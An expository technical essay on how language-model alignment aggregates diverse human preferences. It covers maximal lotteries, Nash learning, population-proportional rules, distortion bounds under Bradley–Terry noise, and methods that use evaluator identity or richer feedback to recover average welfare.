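Under a maximal lottery, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Some critics of voting by lot find this hard to accept. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who thought that only empirical evidence could show whether people would accept voting by lot less readily than other majority rules.

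Choosing by lottery is less objectionable for language models than for elections, because these models usually draw their answers at random anyway. The lottery also mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. In a three-way tie between equal groups, any fixed choice would favour one group for no reason. Still, a user who reads one answer doesn't see that the model might have given another, and random variation would be a serious defect in medical advice.

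Some tasks also need a single text. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested on political questions in 2024, has to produce one statement for each group. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system combines these rankings to choose one. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the usual problem, since AI here helps people reach a collective decision. Majority preferences among the statements can still form a cycle. If five people ranked four statements at random, there would be no statement that beat each of the others by majority in about 14 percent of cases. The predictions add another source of error, because one wrong prediction can reverse a majority.

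### When a narrow majority takes everything

Mixing doesn't necessarily protect minorities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two answers with almost equal support. If 50.1 percent of people prefer the first, a maximal lottery always chooses it, but if a few people change their minds, it always chooses the second.

Munos and colleagues present Nash learning as less sensitive than reward training to small changes in opinion. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle, and a small change in the groups' sizes changes the lottery only slightly. The probabilities do change smoothly within a cycle, but they can jump when an answer gains or loses a majority. The penalty softens these jumps. With two answers, equal base probabilities and $\tau = 0.01$, the majority's choice gets a probability of about 52 percent when the vote is 50.1 to 49.9,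 and more than 99.9 percent when it is 60 to 40.

Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40 percent of evaluators rank X > Y > Z, 35 percent rank Y > Z > X, and 25 percent rank Z > X > Y. The maximal lottery gives X a probability of 50 percent, Y 20 percent and Z 30 percent, so the smallest group's favourite, Z, gets a higher probability than the second-largest group's favourite, Y. Nash learning preserves minority preferences, as Liu and colleagues say it does, only in the sense that the policy doesn't settle on a single answer.

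*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with using lotteries to choose between language models. A maximal lottery can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of people. The paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over plausible changes in the mixture of tasks and people. Nash learning also has a guarantee about average welfare, which the next section explains.

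### Population-proportional rules

If a developer wants each group's influence to match its size, the simplest rule is to pick an evaluator at random and give that person's favourite answer. In the running example, this gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. But the developer can't apply this rule using only pairwise vote shares, because different sets of rankings can produce the same shares even when the evaluators' favourites differ.

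Kim and colleagues use the shares to limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is $x$ prefers it to its strongest rival, so the group can't be larger than

$$u(x) = \min_{y \ne x} P(x \succ y).$$

Their rule gives each answer a probability proportional to $u(x)$. In the running example, $u$ is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so each answer's probability equals the share of people whose favourite it is. The rule also gives probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent in the three-group cycle.

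The proportions aren't always exact. If half the evaluators rank three answers X, M, Y and the other half rank them Y, M, X, the vote on every pair is tied, so the rule gives each answer a third, even though nobody ranks M first. X and Y each get two thirds of their fair share, which is a half. Kim and colleagues prove that with three answers, no method using only vote shares can guarantee more than two thirds.

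No rule can guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share and also always choose a Condorcet winner, because always choosing the winner leaves no probability for any other group's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that chooses each answer $x$ with probability proportional to $u(x)e^{k\,u(x)}$. A higher $k$ favours answers with broad support. In the running example, A's probability rises from 60 percent at $k = 0$ to 92 percent at $k = 10$.

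In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the rule's fully proportional version gave every film at least 49 percent of its fair share, but people preferred its choices to a random film only 60 percent of the time. Borda's rule and the maximal lottery both reached about 77 percent but gave some groups nothing. Under the compromise with $k = 1$, a group could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 0.1 percentage points by misreporting its preferences, compared with 6.1 under Borda's rule and 1.2 under the maximal lottery.

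The results for language models are weaker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to answer questions about favourite colours from simulated preferences. Even with the fully proportional rule, at least one colour got only 9 percent of its fair share. Direct preference optimisation left at least one colour with almost nothing.

Proportionality also protects groups whose preferences a developer would rather ignore. If 95 percent of evaluators want the model to refuse a dangerous request and 5 percent want detailed instructions, the fully proportional rule gives the instructions to one user in twenty. A majority rule gives them only with whatever probability the penalty leaves. For a question about favourite films, the proportional result seems fairer. A developer could first remove answers that violate fixed safety rules and divide the probability among the rest, but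 the evaluators' rankings can't determine which answers to remove.

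## Trying to recover average welfare from comparisons

Vote shares can't reliably identify the answer with the highest welfare, meaning the highest average utility across evaluators. If 60 percent of evaluators prefer A to B and 40 percent prefer B to A, either answer could have the higher welfare, depending on how strongly each side feels.

| The 60 percent prefer A by | The 40 percent prefer B by | Average utility of A minus that of B |
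|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 − 0.36 = −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50 |

If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the votes are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes can be right in both.

Real evaluators are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A hardly ever will. This is commonly described with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each evaluator $i$, who chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big)$. The sharpness $\eta$ is the same for everyone and measures how closely choices follow utilities.

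In the running example, suppose each evaluator's utility is their original grade, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. The average utilities are 0.45 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.10 for C. With perfectly consistent choices, A gets 60 percent of the vote against B. With $\eta = 5$, A gets only 47 percent, because evaluators 1, 2 and 3 prefer A by only 0.25 and so choose B about a fifth of the time, while evaluators 4 and 5 almost never choose A. The noise therefore makes the vote favor B, which has the higher average utility. With $\eta = 10$, evaluators 1, 2 and 3 choose A more consistently, and A wins again with 55 percent.

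If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the utility gap, the vote share would rise linearly with the average gap and would always show which answer had the higher welfare. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for too little. With $\eta = 10$, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance from 50 to 73 percent, and a gap ten times as large raises it only to nearly 100. Halpern and colleagues report that no link except a linear one lets a developer reliably find the better of even two answers.

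For example, suppose 31.6 percent of evaluators value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 68.4 percent value B at 0.1 and A at 0. With $\eta = 10$ the vote is even, although A's average utility is 0.316 and B's is 0.068. The vote would also be even if A and B were swapped, or if every evaluator were indifferent between them. More votes would only give a more precise estimate of the same even split.

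### The best possible guarantee

A rule that can't find the best answer may still guarantee some fraction of its welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by a rule's distortion, a concept from voting theory. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. Distortion is then the highest possible value, over all populations of evaluators, of

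$$\frac{\text{welfare of the best policy}}{\text{welfare of the policy that the rule produces}}.$$

They prove that if each evaluator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

The proof extends the example with the even vote. Suppose there are many answers, and the 68.4 percent value every answer except A at 0.1. The vote on every pair of answers is then even, so A can't be identified from the data. No rule can do better than choosing at random, and with enough answers the choice will nearly always be one other than A. That gives an average welfare of about 0.068, while A would give 0.316, a ratio of 4.6. If the majority's preference is weaker still, and the groups change size to keep the vote even, the ratio approaches $D(10)$, which is 5.0.

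Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise votes, achieves this bound exactly. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(\tfrac14\,u - \ell\,v\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

Let $u$ be an evaluator's utility for an answer from the Nash policy and $v$ their utility for one from the best policy. The 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is the slope of the straight line between the curve's values for gaps of 0 and 1. After averaging over evaluators and answers, the left side of the inequality can't be negative, because the Nash policy never loses on average. The Nash policy's welfare is therefore at least $4\ell$ times that of the best policy, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals $D(\eta)$. The guarantee also holds when the Nash policy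 has to stay close to the base policy, as long as the best policy faces the same limit.

A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons has a weaker guarantee. Training a policy on this reward model, with no limit on its distance from the base policy, puts all the probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. The proof for this case uses the inequality twice, so the bound is squared.

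| Sharpness $\eta$ | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Proven guarantee for pooled comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The true worst case for pooled comparisons may be better than the last column indicates, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice the worst case for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues note that the same bounds apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

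These are worst cases, so they don't show which method is better for a particular prompt. In the running example with $\eta = 10$, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, with a welfare of 0.45. Pooling comparisons, with the three answers sampled equally, ranks B first, with a welfare of 0.70.

### When the comparison data don't match the model

Pooled comparisons can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to the base policy. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one evaluator in 5,000 values only $b$, at 1. Both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose to $c$, but $b$ beats it slightly more often, 0.025 percent of the time against 0.022 percent for $a$, because its few supporters almost always choose it. If the developer samples $c$ about 22,000 times as often as either of the others, these rare wins determine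 the rewards, and $b$ ranks above $a$. Now suppose the base policy almost never writes $c$, and the trained policy has to stay close to it. Training can then only favor $a$ or $b$, and it favors $b$, whose average utility is 500 times lower.

Gölz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the distortion of pooled comparisons can grow exponentially with $\eta$. The distortion can be unlimited if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a comparison independently.

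Such examples need comparison data that differ greatly from the base policy's answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of the standard method that clips extreme rewards. Over a representative range of penalties, this version's distortion is roughly proportional to $\eta B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and in the base policy. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer who collects comparisons of the base model's own answers therefore has little reason to expect an exponential loss.

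### The hidden comparison between people

The normalisation brings back an assumption about comparing people. Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is. If everyone's utilities were one point higher, all choices would stay the same, but the averages of 0.316 and 0.068 would become 1.316 and 1.068, and the ratio would fall from 4.6 to 1.2. The upper limit of 1 also caps how much any one person can count. Gölz and colleagues note that their assumption is weaker than the usual ones in this literature, such as that everyone's utilities add up to the same total.

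The assumption that everyone has the same sharpness $\eta$ matters even more. If we double one evaluator's utilities and halve their $\eta$, their choice probabilities stay the same, but they count twice as much towards welfare. Using the same $\eta$ for everyone therefore treats consistency as a measure of how strongly people feel, so a careful evaluator with mild preferences can appear to care more than a careless one with strong preferences.

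### Why the target has to be an average

In this model, choices reveal only the differences between one person's utilities, so a developer can't detect a constant added to all of them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study which ways of combining rewards are unaffected by such constants. They consider functions that score each answer using only the evaluators' rewards for that answer. They show that, under weak technical conditions, any such function that ranks answers the same way for all rewards that fit the observed preferences must be a weighted sum of the evaluators' rewards plus a constant.

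Other functions, such as the minimum or the product, can change which answer ranks higher when we add a constant to one evaluator's rewards. Suppose two evaluators have rewards of 3 and 1 for one answer, and 2 each for another. The sums are tied, but the second answer has the higher minimum and product. Adding 5 to all the second evaluator's rewards wouldn't change either person's choices, but it makes the rewards 3 and 6 for the first answer and 2 and 7 for the second. The sums are still tied, but the first answer now has the higher minimum and product.

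This is close to the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem, and it too leaves the weights unspecified. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because any others would need a strong justification, but they acknowledge that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Borda's rule is not a counterexample, because an answer's Borda score also depends on people's rewards for other answers and so can differ from its average reward. In one of their examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win 50.3 percent of the vote against either. Borda's rule and direct preference optimisation therefore both favour the medium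 summary.

Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. On a fifth of the questions, changing how often each option was sampled could change the Borda ranking, although the average reward doesn't depend on sampling.

The average is thus the only well-defined target of this kind. But anonymous comparisons don't reveal it, as Shirali and colleagues prove for every continuous model of choice with at least two answers and two types of people.

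### Knowing who gave each judgment

Information about who made which choices can help. Let $m$ be the average utility gap between two answers, in units where $\eta = 1$, and $V$ the variance of that gap across evaluators. The vote share is then approximately

$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

Direct preference optimisation effectively sets $V$ to zero. Shirali and colleagues estimate $V$ from data in which each person has labelled at least two pairs. Suppose A gets 60 percent of the vote. If every evaluator chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, two judgments of that pair by the same person will agree 52 percent of the time. If 60 percent of evaluators always choose A and the rest never do, the two judgments will always agree. A learned model can estimate this agreement from people's judgments of different pairs, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. In a small simulation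 with three types of people, adding the correction moved the learned policy towards the best policy. Making the correction larger than its theoretical value moved it closer still, so the approximation is probably rather crude.

If one person of each type judges every pair, the developer can learn the average exactly, given unlimited data. Surprisingly, the method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Let $\Delta_i$ be type $i$'s utility gap between $x$ and $y$. Then

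$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose } x)}{\Pr(\text{all choose } y)} = \prod_i \frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)} = e^{\sum_i \Delta_i}.$$

The odds among unanimous verdicts therefore give the sum of the gaps. For example, suppose the five evaluators' original grades are their utilities, and they compare A with B. Three prefer A by 1 each and two prefer B by 4 each, so the total favours B by 5. All five would make the same choice only 1.9 percent of the time, but in those cases they would choose B 99.3 percent of the time.

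The method wastes a lot of data when people disagree, because it uses only the pairs on which all types of people agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss function that trains the policy directly and depends on the answers only through the policy's probabilities cannot use the other pairs and still reach the best policy. They tested the method by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium texts. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary training on anonymous labels. But they drew new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels. A developer who knows everyone's type can instead fit one reward model per type and average them, which uses all the data but requires more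 training and storage.

Knowing which groups people belong to also lets a model treat them differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that takes a user's groups into account. With enough data, it achieves the bound $D(\eta)$ in every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy can choose it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

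The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each training participant. Distortion (lower is better) in the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning on everyone's comparisons was worse for the worst-off group than no training. The simulated comparisons followed the ratings exactly, a case the theory's guarantee does not cover. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at a separate part of the data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other groups.

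### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the comparisons anonymous and instead assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Let $t$ be the average amount by which people's utility for $x$ exceeds their utility for $y$, and let $e$ be a random evaluator's deviation from that average. The vote share for $x$ is the average of $\sigma(t+e)$. If $t = 0$, positive and negative deviations cancel and the vote is even. The share rises with $t$, so $x$ gets a majority exactly when it has the higher average utility.

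Under this assumption, a developer only has to follow the majority on each pair. The sign estimator therefore looks for the reward that contradicts the fewest choices, as Kemeny's rule does. Finding that reward exactly is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation much like the Soft Kemeny loss.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard fit can be wrong even for symmetric populations. If the feature differences between answers are normally distributed, the fit recovers an average of the evaluators' feature weights that gives less influence to people with firmer preferences. Each evaluator's influence is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs of answers, where $p$ is their probability of choosing the first answer. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.05 for someone who favors one answer in each pair with 95 percent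 probability.

Symmetry is a strong assumption when the population has two camps. In the first row of the opening table, the average gap is −0.3. Sixty percent of evaluators are 0.4 above it and 40 percent are 0.6 below it, so the deviations aren't symmetric, and the majority prefers the answer with lower average welfare. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with a similar case, in which 70 percent of people gain 1 from an answer and the others lose at least 3. If the loss is 3, the answer gets 53 percent of the vote although its average effect is −0.2. With only two answers, the sign estimator and the standard method both follow the majority, so they would make the same mistake here.

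Their main test used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's responses to about 500 survey questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a linear utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true feature weights was about 63 degrees for the standard method and 41 for the sign estimator. The standard method ranked 12 or 13 percent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8 percent for the sign estimator.

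The sign estimator also did better than a method that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. The simulated population wasn't built to be symmetric, so the estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But the simulated people disagreed only mildly, with a typical pair differing by about 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring an answer. The version Aouad and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 adds tests on real human feedback, where the estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method. This doesn't show that it found the highest average utility, which nobody knows for real evaluators.

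### Asking evaluators for more

Slightly richer questions can reveal much more, though each approach needs its own assumptions. With one comparison per person, an even vote may mean that nobody cares or that two camps strongly disagree. A second comparison from the same people helps distinguish these cases, because members of a camp tend to answer related questions in related ways. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, both assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under further mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how types of evaluator are distributed in the population.

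One of these results assumes Bradley–Terry noise, and the other assumes that people always choose what they prefer. Without noise, doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change any of their choices, so the developer still has to decide how much each person counts.

A developer who knew this distribution could also pursue goals other than the average. For example, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a developer may prefer the first because it treats people more equally. To maximize the product of utilities, the developer again needs a zero point for each person. A weighted sum of features supplies one if an answer whose features are all zero has a utility of zero.

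Collecting more comparisons isn't enough if the rule ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound still holds for any rule that gives an answer that loses every majority contest a probability of at most $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of answers. Nash learning and Borda's rule both meet this condition. To do better, a rule must sometimes favour an answer that loses to every other one because a minority feels strongly about it, which many evaluators might find hard to accept.

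Asking people for the best of three answers can distinguish between populations that split evenly on every pair. For example, an answer might be everybody's second choice in one population and the favourite of half the people in another. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such choices identify essentially the whole distribution of utilities. The proof assumes that each choice reflects an underlying utility and requires further conditions on the structure of the population.

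Developers can also record how long each choice takes, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. This takes almost no extra effort, but it requires an assumption about how speed relates to strength of preference. If that relationship differs between people, slow readers will look indifferent. Preferences between long answers will also look weaker unless the developer corrects for length.

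### Keeping several reward functions

A developer can also use several reward functions instead of combining everyone's preferences into one score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues fit a small set of weighted reward functions and train a separate policy for each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer the first equals the share of evaluators who prefer it. The set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if the average squared difference between that weight and that share is at most $\varepsilon$.

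The set can be small no matter how many evaluators there are. Suppose we pick $k$ evaluators at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 reward functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. The researchers also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of accuracy.

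In practice, nobody knows the evaluators' reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. The researchers therefore add one reward model at a time, training each on the error the earlier ones leave and then readjusting the weights. Training requires several judgments for each pair, but not the evaluators' identities.

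They tested this with Llama 3 8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three contained human judgments, and the other used scores from reward models. On new prompts, two to four reward functions were enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward function that always sides completely with one answer. When votes split 60 to 40, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16. The gains levelled off at around six reward functions. The functions in each set also ranked sample answers in clearly different ways, though less so for a small dataset of summaries.

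The benchmark in this experiment is fairly easy to beat. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60 to 40 split, so the result doesn't show that a set of reward functions predicts votes better than one such model. The set's advantage is that each policy can follow one coherent point of view. Even if the set matches every pairwise vote, the share of its reward functions that put a given answer first among three or more may be wrong.

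Pairwise calibration doesn't recover average welfare either, since both populations in the opening table could have the same set of reward functions. But if users can choose between the policies, 60 percent can have A and 40 percent can have B, and the developer doesn't need to know how strongly either side feels. If the system instead picks a policy at random for each user, it will give A 60 percent of the time in both populations, whichever answer has the higher welfare.
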